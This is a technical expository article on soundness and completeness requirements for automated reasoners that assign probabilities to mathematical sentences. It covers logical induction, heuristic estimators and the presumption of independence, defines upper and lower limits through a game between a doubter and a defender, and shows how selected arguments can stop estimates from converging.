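# Soundness and completeness as requirements for automated reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical sentences

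## Reasoners that give probabilities to mathematical sentences

A mathematical sentence is a statement in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, that is either true or false. Most programs that reason about such sentences search for a proof and report nothing until they find one. Others return a probability, such as 0.97 for an unsettled conjecture, and update it as they receive further arguments. Researchers have proposed two requirements for programs that assign probabilities. Completeness requires the program to eventually assign a high probability to every true sentence. Soundness requires much less. If the probability of a true sentence falls to zero, some argument must be able to raise it again.

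### Truth and proof

Both requirements concern truth, which differs from provability. A sentence of arithmetic is true if the whole numbers are as it describes them. It is provable from a list of axioms if a finite chain of logical steps leads from those axioms to the sentence. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a list of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and can be written out by a program, then some true sentence of arithmetic cannot be proved from it. He also showed that the sentence stating the consistency of those axioms cannot be proved from them.

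Gödel's examples of unprovable truths refer to proofs and axioms, which makes them look exotic, but Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, suspect that most unprovable truths are far more ordinary. Suppose a complicated function f outputs 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no pattern and no bias, and consider the sentence "for every N above 100, more than 1% of the first N outputs are 1". If the outputs were coin flips, the chance of this failing for even one N would be below one in 10²⁷, so the sentence is almost certainly true. But a proof would need to use some structure in f, and f has none. This explanation of unprovability is a conjecture, and its proponents expect that nobody could prove a typical case of it. The example still shows why someone might want a reasoner that can be confident without a proof.

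Logicians sort sentences by how far checking can settle them, and two classes matter here. A universal sentence, or Π1 sentence, says that every number has some mechanically checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is an example. A single counterexample refutes a false universal sentence, but no finite amount of checking can establish a true one. A Π2 sentence says that for every number there is another that stands in some mechanically checkable relation to it. The twin prime conjecture has this form, since it says that for every number n there is a prime p larger than n such that p + 2 is also prime. Checking does even less to settle Π2 sentences. Finding a pair of twin primes above one n doesn't show that there is a pair above every n, and a long search that finds none doesn't rule out a pair further on.

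### Why the laws of probability ask too much

The obvious way to build the reasoner is to apply probability theory to sentences. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives three rules for doing so. A trivially true sentence gets probability 1, logically equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and the probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B". An assignment that obeys these rules is called coherent.

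The second rule is a problem because every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth relative to the axioms, which imply both. A coherent reasoner that accepts the axioms must therefore give every theorem probability 1, however long its shortest proof is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum. If it is false, the same reasoning gives it probability 0. A person who has not computed the digit would give the claim a probability of about one in ten, which the rules forbid.

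Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that coherent assignments correspond exactly to probability distributions over the models of the axioms, meaning the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure of a sentence that holds in some of these structures and fails in others, such as the statement that the axioms are consistent, but it must be certain about any sentence the axioms prove or disprove, however long the proof.

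Coherence therefore rules out changing one's mind just by thinking for longer, without observing anything new, as working mathematicians ordinarily do. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use the name "Savage's challenge", after the statistician Leonard Savage, for the problem of representing uncertainty so that one can learn from thinking or computing alone. One patch, which goes back to Ian Hacking in the 1960s, requires the probabilities of A and B to respect "A implies B" only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before the proof, which is when they are needed.

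### Two designs

Garrabrant and colleagues let probabilities change with time. A slow deductive process proves theorems one at a time, and each day the reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence. The goal is to give theorems high probabilities well before the deductive process proves them. Their algorithm, logical induction, achieves this in the long run, and for digits of π that are too far out to compute, its probabilities for "this digit is a 7" settle near 10%. The probabilities become coherent only in the limit of infinite time, so the algorithm avoids the problem of the previous section at every finite stage. Its inventors call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

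Christiano and colleagues start from the proof checker, a program that takes a sentence and a purported proof and returns "proved", "refuted", or, if the text is not a valid proof, "?". They replace it with a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a sentence φ and a finite set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and always returns a number between 0 and 1, written Ẽ(φ, π₁, …, πₙ). This number does not depend on time. An argument is any reasoning the program can read, including a proof.

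The checker needs only one valid proof, but the estimator takes a set of arguments, because arguments that fall short of proof can conflict. Alice may have a reason to think φ true and Bob a reason to think it false, and the estimator has to combine the two. It must also return a probability when the set is empty. Christiano and colleagues mention a very crude default, which multiplies the probabilities of the parts of a sentence as if they were unrelated. Under this default, a universal sentence behaves like an infinite list of claims joined by "and", so almost every such sentence starts at probability zero. Soundness concerns whether good arguments can always raise the probability of the true ones above zero.

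The same program can estimate quantities as well as the probabilities of sentences. Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ) is a best guess at the value of X. A sentence is the special case where X is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

### The twin prime estimate

Christiano and colleagues want an estimator to capture a kind of reasoning that is common in number theory. Their main example, taken from a 2012 essay by the mathematician Terence Tao, is estimating the number of twin primes up to N.

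By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x between 1 and N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is x + 2. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that both are prime, so the argument for infinitely many twin primes uses the presumption of independence, which treats two events as independent until somebody notices a connection between them. Under this presumption, x and x + 2 are both prime with probability about 1/ln² N, so the expected number of twin prime pairs up to N is about N/ln² N, which grows without bound. Applying the presumption again, across different values of x, gives probability 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

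The two events are related, which changes the estimate. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Two unrelated numbers are both not divisible by 3 with probability (2/3)² = 4/9. For x and x + 2, this happens only when x has remainder 2 on division by 3, which has probability 1/3, so the estimate should be multiplied by 3/4. The prime 5 contributes a factor of 15/16, the prime 7 a factor of 35/36, and so on. The product of these factors over all odd primes is the twin prime constant C₂ = 0.660…. The corrected estimate is 2C₂N/ln² N, about 30% above the first one. The Hardy–Littlewood conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N. The conjecture agrees with the numerical evidence but had no proof as of 2022.

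The only primes that differ by 1 are 2 and 3, because one of x and x + 1 is always even. Before any correction, however, the estimate for pairs x, x + 1 is again N/ln² N, which gives probability 1 to the false sentence that infinitely many such pairs exist. The correction for divisibility by 2, which doubled the estimate for twin primes, multiplies this one by zero.

An estimate of this kind can therefore go wrong in two ways, and its probability accounts for only one of them. The first is chance. The method expects about one twin prime pair between 10,000 and 10,100, like the one head expected from 100 coins that each land heads 1% of the time. Such coins give no heads more than a third of the time, so finding no pair would not be surprising. The second is an overlooked connection, such as the fact that one number in each consecutive pair is even. Christiano and colleagues say that their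 probabilities measure only chance. An estimate of 1 means that a sentence is certain if no relevant connection has been overlooked, and reading it as unconditional certainty is a mistake. For this reason, a requirement such as soundness has to consider the arguments an estimator might still receive as well as its current estimate.

### What an estimator should satisfy

Number theorists apply the presumption by judgement. To turn it into a program, Christiano and colleagues list six properties that they want from an estimator whatever set of arguments it has received:

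- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: Ẽ(aX + bY) = aẼ(X) + bẼ(Y) for constants a and b, given the same arguments on both sides.
- The estimator respects proofs. If someone can prove that X ≥ 0, then some corresponding argument keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever else the set contains.
- An argument that is irrelevant to X leaves the estimate of X alone.
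- Order and repetition make no difference. Hearing the same argument twice counts once.
- If the arguments give no reason to think X and Y related, then Ẽ(XY) = Ẽ(X)Ẽ(Y), which is the presumption of independence.

The fourth and sixth are informal, because nobody has a general definition of "irrelevant" or of "a reason to think X and Y related". The others are exact, and they exclude simple proposals. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds on X and returns the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B be two quantities, each either 0 or 1, about which nothing else is provable. The product AB is also 0 or 1, so its estimate is 1/2, although treating A and B as independent would suggest 1/4. The products A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) likewise get 1/2 each. The four estimates therefore sum to 2, but the four products always sum to 1, so linearity fails.

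Cumulant propagation, also from Christiano and colleagues, is a more serious candidate. It works through a calculation step by step, tracking the correlations among intermediate values that the arguments identify and setting the rest to zero. By their account, it has every property on the list except respect for proofs. For example, let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the covariance (a measure of how far two quantities move together) be 0.9 between X and Y and 0.9 between Y and Z. If no argument identifies the covariance between X and Z, the method sets it to zero and estimates the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2. This contradicts a one-line proof that the mean of a square cannot be negative.

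Replacing negative estimates with 0 discards the information behind them, and a simple version of this repair breaks linearity. A better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which raises the answer to a sensible 0.42. For interactions among larger groups of variables, Christiano and colleagues know of no repair that avoids an exponential slowdown.

The list deliberately omits one attractive property, that every valid argument moves the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator can guarantee it. For example, suppose three unknowns are each +1 or −1, and their estimated sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 rightly moves the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually exploit this.

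*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) reported no known estimator with all six properties, and that very probably still holds. The paper came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that has continued to work on the question. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), discusses linearity and respect for proofs in the case of logical circuits and reports little other work on the problem. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. ARC's summary of that work still describes the heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm.

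The later successes concern accuracy on typical cases, whereas the 2022 list requires good behaviour on every case and under every set of arguments. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the programme, describes an estimator for the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple type of neural network. The estimator reaches a given accuracy, averaged over random settings of the network's weights, with less computation than running the network on random inputs. ARC also reports fairly general methods for quantities that can be written as averages of random products. The same researcher concedes that ARC does not fully understand what an estimator should do when someone points out a piece of structure, which is the purpose of arguments in the original design.

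### Deductive and inductive estimates

The definition of a heuristic estimator does not specify what kind of reasoning it may use, and this affects how informative a soundness claim is. One example is the task of estimating how often a boolean circuit outputs 1 when its inputs are random. A boolean circuit combines a row of input bits through gates such as AND and OR until one output bit remains.

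One way to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 is to run it on random inputs. If it outputs 1 on all of 1,000 random inputs, that is strong evidence that the true frequency is close to 1. Christiano and colleagues grant that this evidence is more convincing than any heuristic argument for the same conclusion, since no overlooked connection can undermine it. But it doesn't explain why the output is always 1, and the test would give the same result if someone had scrambled the circuit's design beyond recognition. Reasoning of this sort, from observed instances to a general rule, is inductive.

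A deductive estimator works from the definition of the circuit to its consequences. The simplest version gives each input bit probability 1/2, then calculates a probability for each gate in turn, multiplying the two incoming probabilities at an AND gate and applying the corresponding rule at other gates. On a small three-input circuit that Christiano and colleagues work through, this method gives 30/64, while the true frequency is 1/4. The estimate is wrong because two AND gates share an input and the method treats them as independent. An argument that accounts for the shared input could correct the estimate.

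The two kinds of reasoning also respond very differently to the same data. Suppose the circuit has 30 input bits, and so about a billion possible inputs, and a deductive estimator starts with an estimate of 1/2. It is then given 1,000 particular inputs on which the output is 1. Each of these outputs is 1/2 higher than expected, but is only one of about a billion terms in the average, so the estimate rises from 0.5 to about 0.5000005. An inductive estimator treats the 1,000 cases as a sample of the rest, and its estimate rises almost to 1. The inductive estimate is probably more accurate. The deductive estimate will approach 1 only if someone finds the feature of the circuit that produces all those 1s.

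Logical induction takes the inductive approach. According to Christiano and colleagues, it would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when given the argument from independence, but it would come to rely on such arguments after a run of successful predictions.

The distinction has no formal definition. Banning randomness would not define it, because a program could choose 1,000 test inputs by a fixed, random-looking formula and still generalise from them. A deductive estimator may also use randomness to pick which parts of the circuit to examine. The working rule at ARC is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Researchers there now use "mechanistic" to mean much the same as "deductive".

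## How to state soundness and completeness precisely

A requirement on an estimator has to cover the arguments the estimator might still receive, including arguments chosen to mislead it. Christiano and colleagues do this with two limits, which are easiest to understand as a contest between two people.

### The upper and lower limits

A doubter wants the estimate for a sentence φ to be low, and a defender wants it to be high. The doubter goes first and presents any finite set of arguments. The defender then adds any finite number of further arguments, and the contest ends. Neither can withdraw an argument. The upper limit of φ is the estimate that results when both play as well as they can. Writing A and B for finite sets of arguments,

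upper limit of φ = inf over A of (sup over B ⊇ A of Ẽ(φ, B)).

The sup is the highest estimate the defender can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, once the doubter has presented A. The inf is the lowest value to which the doubter can bring the sup. If the upper limit is 0.8, whatever anyone has argued so far, someone can bring the estimate back to 0.8 or as near to it as they like.

For the lower limit, the defender goes first and the doubter replies:

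lower limit of φ = sup over A of (inf over B ⊇ A of Ẽ(φ, B)).

A lower limit of 0.8 means that for any level below 0.8, such as 0.79 or 0.799, the defender can present arguments after which no reply takes the estimate below that level.

For the sentence "there are only finitely many twin primes", the doubter presents the argument from independence, and the estimate falls to 0. The defender can raise it again only by pointing out a connection between "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" that makes pairs far rarer than expected. If no such argument exists, the upper limit is 0, and Christiano and colleagues call the sentence heuristically implausible.

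The upper limit can be 0 even if the estimate never reaches 0. Suppose the doubter has one argument that permanently caps the estimate at 1/2, another that caps it at 1/4, another at 1/8, and so on. After any finite number of these arguments, the cap is still above 0, but the doubter can make it as small as they like, so the upper limit is 0. Testing an estimator by looking for estimates of exactly 0 would miss this case.

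The lower limit never exceeds the upper limit. Let the defender choose any opening set A and the doubter any opening set A′, and give the estimator both sets together. The resulting estimate is at least as high as the lowest one the doubter could force after A, because adding A′ is one possible reply to A. It is also no higher than the highest one the defender could force after A′, because adding A is one possible reply to A′. Since this holds for every A and A′, no lower bound that the defender can secure exceeds any upper bound that the doubter can impose.

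This proof relies on the rule that the order of arguments makes no difference. If an estimator accepted the conclusion of the first argument it received and ignored the rest, whoever moved first would win. The upper limit would then be 0 and the lower limit 1.

Negation swaps the two limits. By linearity, the estimate for "not φ" is always 1 minus the estimate for φ, so a defender of "not φ" is a doubter of φ. The contest for the upper limit of "not φ" is therefore the contest for the lower limit of φ with the scores reversed, which gives

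upper limit of "not φ" = 1 − lower limit of φ.

If φ has limits 0.2 and 0.7, for example, "not φ" has limits 0.3 and 0.8.

When the two limits of φ are equal, then for any margin of error, some finite set of arguments brings the estimate within that margin of the common value, and no further argument moves it back outside that margin. When the limits differ, two people who keep arguing can move the estimate back and forth between the two limits forever.

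### Four requirements

Each requirement concerns every true sentence φ:

- Soundness: the upper limit of φ is above 0.
- Strong soundness: the lower limit of φ is above 0.
- Weak completeness: the upper limit of φ is 1.
- Strong completeness: the lower limit of φ is 1.

Strong completeness implies both strong soundness and weak completeness, and each of these implies soundness. Strong soundness and weak completeness do not imply each other. An estimate that settles at 0.3 for a true sentence is consistent with strong soundness but breaks weak completeness, and an estimate that swings between 0 and 1 does the reverse.

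The requirements also constrain false sentences, because the negation of a false sentence is true. If φ is false, soundness requires its lower limit to be below 1, and strong soundness requires its upper limit to be below 1. Weak completeness requires φ's lower limit to be 0, and strong completeness requires its upper limit to be 0. The table applies these conditions to four ways an estimate can behave.

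| Estimate for φ | Lower limit | Upper limit | Broken if φ is true | Broken if φ is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles at 1 | 1 | 1 | None | All four |
| Settles at 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Weak and strong completeness | Weak and strong completeness |
| Settles at 0 | 0 | 0 | All four | None |
| Swings for ever between 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | Strong soundness, strong completeness | Strong soundness, strong completeness |

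In this table, an estimate violates soundness only if it settles at 0 for a true sentence or at 1 for a false one. Soundness therefore still allows an estimate to settle at 0.000001 for a true sentence or at 0.999999 for a false one.

Weak completeness is easy to satisfy in an uninformative way, as the last row shows. When the estimate for φ keeps swinging between 0 and 1, the estimates for φ and "not φ" both have an upper limit of 1. An estimator that always followed the longest argument would therefore satisfy weak completeness for every sentence without distinguishing any truth from any falsehood. Strong completeness requires the estimate to settle at 1 for every true sentence and at 0 for every false one, which does distinguish them, but no program can achieve this for all of arithmetic. Anyone who writes "the reasoner becomes confident of every truth" into a specification should say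 which form they mean.

### A reasoner indexed by days

Much of the literature describes a reasoner that receives no explicit arguments and instead assigns φ a probability Pₙ(φ) on each day n. In this setting, the first player picks a day and the second picks that day or a later one. The value of the contest when the doubter goes first is

inf over n of (sup over m ≥ n of Pₘ(φ)),

which mathematicians call the lim sup of the sequence. The value when the defender goes first is the lim inf. Soundness now says that every true sentence has a lim sup above 0, and strong soundness that it has a lim inf above 0. Weak completeness says that the lim sup is 1, and strong completeness that the lim inf is 1. If a theory gives each sentence a single fixed probability, both limits equal that number, and the weak and strong forms coincide.

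They also coincide for logical induction. Garrabrant and colleagues treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices, where a share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Their algorithm sets the prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If the price of φ kept swinging between 0.3 and 0.6, a program could buy at the bottom and sell at the top, gaining about 0.3 per share on every swing. Its profits would grow without limit, which the algorithm rules out, so the price must converge.

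*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, presents this convergence theorem alongside a theorem on non-dogmatism. If the axioms neither prove nor refute φ, the limiting price of φ lies strictly between 0 and 1. Provided that the axioms are true, logical induction therefore satisfies both forms of soundness, because only sentences that the axioms refute have a limiting price of 0. It fails both forms of completeness, because every unprovable truth has a limiting price below 1, like the sentence at 0.3 in the table.

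The players have more control in the contest over arguments, because they choose what the estimator learns. In the day-indexed contest they choose only when to look and cannot change the reasoner's history. A guarantee for one fixed schedule of days is therefore weaker than the same guarantee against every possible choice of arguments.

### Where the names come from

In logic, a proof system is sound if everything it proves is true. It is complete, in the sense relevant here, if every truth has a proof. Christiano and colleagues chose the word "soundness" by analogy with the logical term. If a sound estimator becomes certain of a sentence and no further argument can change that, the sentence is true.

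The rule for negation connects this reading to the definition. Suppose φ has a lower limit of 1, so that arguments can bring its estimate arbitrarily close to 1 and keep it there. Then "not φ" has an upper limit of 0. Soundness forbids a true sentence from having an upper limit of 0, so "not φ" is false and φ is true. The argument also works in reverse, so soundness is equivalent to every sentence with a lower limit of 1 being true.

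The new definitions include the old ones. For example, we can turn an ordinary proof checker into an estimator that returns 1 if its arguments include a proof of φ, 0 if they include a proof of "not φ", and 1/2 otherwise. If the axioms are consistent, its estimates settle at 1 for provable sentences, 0 for refutable ones, and 1/2 for the rest. This estimator is sound if no true sentence is refutable, or equivalently, if every provable sentence is true. It is complete, in either form, if every true sentence is provable, which Gödel's theorem rules out for the usual axioms of arithmetic.

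Computer scientists use both words for interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier that has limited computing power and can toss coins. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement with high probability. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with small probability.

Shen (2011), in *Are Random Axioms Useful?*, sketches a standard example with a prover, Merlin, and a verifier, Arthur. The statement to be proved is a quantified Boolean formula, which makes a claim about finitely many true-or-false variables, each introduced by "for all" or "there is". A formula that begins with "for all" becomes the claim that a certain polynomial P, with values in a finite field, equals 1 at both 0 and 1. P is defined by a sequence of operations that would take Arthur far too long to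 expand, so Merlin writes out a polynomial and claims that it is P. Arthur checks its values at 0 and 1, then picks a random element r of the field and asks Merlin to justify the polynomial's value at r in the same way. A wrong polynomial agrees with P at no more than d points, where d is the larger of the two degrees, so in a field with q elements it agrees with P at r with probability at most d/q.

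Shen uses "soundness" in a similar sense for proofs with random axioms. A reasoner can toss a coin n times and add the axiom that no program shorter than n − 1,000 bits prints the resulting string, which is false with probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. It can add several axioms like this, as long as the known bounds on their chances of being false add up to at most a fixed limit ε. In *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013) prove that the probability of deriving any false statement is then at most ε, and they call this theorem soundness. They also prove that if a particular sentence is derived with probability above ε, ordinary axioms already prove it, though the random axioms may make the proof much shorter.

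The probability in these results comes from coin tosses, and the bound applies once a finite procedure has finished. A heuristic estimator's probability is the degree of belief it outputs, and the definition of soundness involves no coin tosses. The definition also covers every argument that anyone could ever add, so no single conversation can show that a sentence's lower limit is 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe heuristic estimators as interactive proof systems with very weak guarantees. In return, they hope for estimators that work with realistic provers. Known interactive proofs can verify any statement that has an exponentially long proof, but the prover must do exponentially much computation.

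The interactive-proof and estimator versions of completeness differ mainly in scope. For interactive proofs, completeness applies to a chosen class of statements, such as true quantified Boolean formulas, while the estimator's version applies to all true sentences of arithmetic. *Propositional Measure Logic* (Aragão, 2025) has the closest match for the estimator's soundness. It defines "soundness" to mean that every true formula has positive probability, but it gives each formula a single number and has no counterpart to further arguments.

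### Why estimates fail to settle

The upper and lower limits would always agree if every estimate converged. Estimates can fail to converge because someone chooses which facts the estimator sees.

In the earlier sum of three unknowns, one correct proof made the estimate worse by 1, and with more terms the error can grow far more. Suppose a quantity is the sum of a million terms, each either +0.001 or −0.001, and the estimator can learn about a term only from an argument that calculates it. The estimator counts each unexamined term as 0, its average value. The standard deviation of the sum is 1, so the true total is very probably between −3 and 3. About half a million of the terms are negative, though, and presenting only those brings the estimate to about −500. Presenting the remaining terms corrects the estimate, but it becomes reliable only after the estimator has received a large fraction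 of them.

With an infinite sum, the damage can be permanent. Christiano and colleagues consider the series

X = f(1)/1^(2/3) + f(2)/2^(2/3) + f(3)/3^(2/3) + …,

where f is a complicated function that takes the values +1 and −1 without bias or pattern. If its values were fair coin flips, the variance of X would be the sum of 1/x^(4/3) over all x, which is about 3.6. This gives a standard deviation of about 1.9, and the series would converge with probability 1. The sizes of the terms, however, add up to infinity. The first N of them total about 3N^(1/3) − 2.4, and roughly half of that comes from negative terms. A doubter who presents every negative term up to N therefore takes the estimate of X to about −(1.5N^(1/3) − 1.2).

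This passes −100 when N is about 307,000, by which point the doubter has presented about 154,000 terms. The exact N depends on f and would typically vary by about 9,000 in either direction. If the doubter had instead presented all 307,000 terms, positive and negative, the remaining uncertainty about X would have had a standard deviation of only about 0.2.

Let φ be the sentence "from some point on, every partial sum of this series is positive". Before any argument, φ has probability 1/2 by symmetry. After the doubter's 154,000 terms, φ can be true only if the unseen terms add up to about 100 or more, but the standard deviation of their sum is at most 1.9. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the probability of this below 1 in 10⁶⁰⁰, so the estimate for φ has fallen almost to 0.

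The defender now presents positive terms. Once these extend to about x = 2.4 million, the running total is +100 and the estimate is almost 1. The doubter can bring the total back to −100 by presenting the negative terms up to about 8.1 million, and the defender can reverse it again with the positive terms up to about 19 million. Each reversal takes longer than the last but is still finite, and the players can push the total as far beyond ±100 as they like. Therefore, the lower limit of φ is 0 and its upper limit is 1.

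The same is true of "not φ". One of the two sentences is true, so the estimator violates strong soundness. It still satisfies soundness for both, because a defender can always bring the probability back up. This is why soundness is defined with the upper limit. If an estimator responds to correct calculations in this way, one can require that good arguments can always bring a true sentence's probability back up, but not that the probability eventually stays above some positive level.

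Knowing that the answer lies within fixed bounds doesn't stop an estimate from oscillating. The probability of φ is between 0 and 1 by definition, and it still oscillates. Christiano and colleagues make the same point with a quantity that they cut off at −1 and 1, whose estimate can be made to oscillate between those bounds forever.

The outcome depends on whether the sizes of the terms have a finite total. If x^(2/3) is replaced by x², the sizes add up to about 1.64, and the terms after the first N total less than 1/N. Once someone has presented the first N terms, no selection of later terms can change the sign of the sum if it is already further than 1/N from zero. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a similar condition would make estimates converge in general, but they don't know how to define it. They believe that the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. They say the whole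 project would be called into question if carefully selected arguments could prevent convergence for arbitrary quantities.

The example also assumes that nobody can find structure in f, since an argument about its overall pattern might permanently settle the sign of X.

### Debate does not solve the problem

Christiano and colleagues show that letting both sides choose arguments, so that each corrects the other's selection, fails even if they take turns and every argument has the same length.

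Suppose f(x) in the same series is instead 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. Its average is still 0, and the series still converges with probability 1. In each round the defender presents the largest unused positive term, and the doubter replies with the unused negative term that is largest in absolute value. The 2s are half as common as the −1s, so after n rounds the defender has presented the 2s up to about x = 3n, while the doubter has presented the −1s only up to about x = 1.5n.

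The estimator therefore has every term up to 1.5n, but only 2s between 1.5n and 3n. These extra terms add about 0.6n^(1/3) to the estimate, an amount that passes 100 after a little under five million rounds and keeps growing. The true sum is very probably within a few units of zero. The probability assigned to "from some point on, every partial sum is positive" approaches 1 whether or not the sentence is true. The defender wins only because each 2 moves the estimate further than each −1. If the values were −2 and 1, the doubter would win. Christiano and colleagues add that a variant of the example makes the debate itself oscillate forever.

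### Selecting proofs

Abram Demski's essay *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that the trouble can arise even when every argument is a proof. Suppose a computable probability assignment P respects "and", "or" and "not", gives no theorem of arithmetic probability 0, and updates by conditioning on theorems. Then for any sentence x with probability strictly between 0 and 1, someone can choose theorems that drive the probability of x as low or as high as they like. The proof is due primarily to Scott Garrabrant.

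It starts by finding a theorem t to which P assigns a probability of at most 1/2 given x. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, given x, P would assign every theorem a probability above 1/2 and every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. Comparing these probabilities with 1/2 would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

The selector now shows the reasoner "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is. This rules out the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half of the probability of x, and no cases where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. Ten such theorems take a sentence from even odds to about 1 in 1,000. Theorems of the form "c implies x", where c is refutable, raise the odds again in a similar way. A proof or disproof of x would end the process, but if the axioms neither prove nor refute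 x, it can continue forever.

The axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. A mathematician who learns this may reasonably become less confident of the axiom, which is a milder case of the same effect. The theorem about P is stronger evidence than the series because it covers a whole class of reasoners and makes no assumption about a structureless function.

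Some reasoners outside this class do settle. A later essay, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, describes one designed by Sam Eisenstat. The reasoner begins with a distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability. It models the order in which sentences will be proved as a sequence of draws from μ, rejecting any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic. When a sentence is proved, the reasoner updates on the fact that it came next in the sequence.

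As long as φ is undecided, φ could be the next sentence drawn, so its probability is at least μ(φ). By the same reasoning, it is at most 1 − μ(not φ). No ordering of proofs can push the probability outside this range, and the probabilities converge to values that depend only on which sentences are eventually proved. If everything proved is true, this reasoner satisfies strong soundness, so a reasoner can be strongly sound even when the arguments it sees are selected. But the range may be very wide. If μ(φ) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a selector could still mislead the reasoner badly before the probability of φ settled. The reasoner also accepts only proved sentences, so it cannot use something like the twin prime estimate.

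Eisenstat's reasoner models where its information comes from. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* reports a comment that the original problem comes from ignoring the source. By analogy, if someone shows you balls from a ball pit, your conclusion about the mix of colours should depend on whether they pick at random. Christiano and colleagues make a similar point about arguments. If you know someone chose an argument to make the estimate as high as possible, you should take into account that they found nothing stronger. A heuristic estimator cannot do this, because it makes no assumptions about how its arguments were selected.

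ARC's later work still lists selected arguments as a challenge. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* discusses surprise accounting, which penalises an argument for each computation it contains. The doubter's list of 154,000 negative terms would score badly, while a short argument that identified real structure in f would score well. The penalty would help people search for good arguments to give an estimator, but would not stop a selected argument from misleading the estimator.

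## Why completeness for all truths cannot be had

Christiano and colleagues do not expect even an ideal estimator to be complete. They argue informally that a reasonable judge should remain uncertain about many complicated questions, however many arguments the judge hears. One of their examples of heuristic reasoning shows what such a question can look like. It concerns whether SHA-256, a standard hash function that scrambles its input into 256 output bits, gives an output of all zeros for at least one 256-bit input. If the outputs for the 2²⁵⁶ inputs were independent and random, the probability that at least one was all zeros would be about 1 − 1/e, or 0.63. A judge who knows nothing more about the function can reasonably stay at 0.63.

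Someone with unlimited time could settle this question by trying every input. For a sentence about all whole numbers, there may be no such search, yet completeness still requires that decisive arguments exist if the sentence is true. This makes completeness seem unreasonable, but it doesn't show that no estimator could be complete. To show that, Christiano and colleagues use self-reference.

### A sentence about its own upper limit

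The proof uses a sentence G meaning "the upper limit of G is below 1". It isn't obvious that arithmetic contains such a sentence, since G must refer to both an estimator and itself.

The upper limit of φ is below 1 if there are a finite set of arguments A and a fraction q below 1 such that Ẽ(φ, B) ≤ q for every finite set B that contains A. This can be stated as a claim about whole numbers, because sentences and finite sets of arguments can be coded as numbers, and arithmetic can describe what a program does with a number.

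G cannot talk about itself by containing a copy of its own text, because that copy would need to contain another copy, and so on. Instead, let D be the following formula, which has a blank marked x:

"Take formula number x and write the number x in its blank. The resulting sentence has an upper limit below 1."

D is a formula, so it has a code number d. Let G be the sentence we get by writing d in D's blank. G is then a claim about the sentence we get by writing d in the blank of formula number d. Formula number d is D, so that sentence is G itself. Christiano and colleagues call this "quining", after quines, which are programs that print their own text.

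With G in hand, the argument has four lines:

1. G is true exactly when its upper limit is below 1.
2. If the upper limit of G is below 1, then G is true. Weak completeness requires every true sentence to have an upper limit of 1, so the estimator is not weakly complete.
3. If the upper limit of G is 1, then G is false, so "not G" is true.
4. In that case the upper limit of "not G" is 0, so again the estimator is not weakly complete.

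Christiano and colleagues don't state line 2, but it is correct. Their conclusion that weak completeness is impossible depends on line 4, which doesn't follow from the lines before it.

### The gap in the last line

By the rule for negation, the upper limit of "not G" is 1 minus the *lower* limit of G, so that upper limit is 0 only if the lower limit of G is 1. The assumption in line 3 is only that the upper limit of G is 1, so the lower limit can be anything from 0 to 1.

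The conclusion still holds for most of these values. If the lower limit of G is 0.4, for example, then "not G" has an upper limit of 0.6. The number in line 4 is wrong, but "not G" is still a truth whose upper limit is below 1. The conclusion fails only if the lower limit of G is 0. G and "not G" then both have an upper limit of 1, so weak completeness holds for whichever of them is true.

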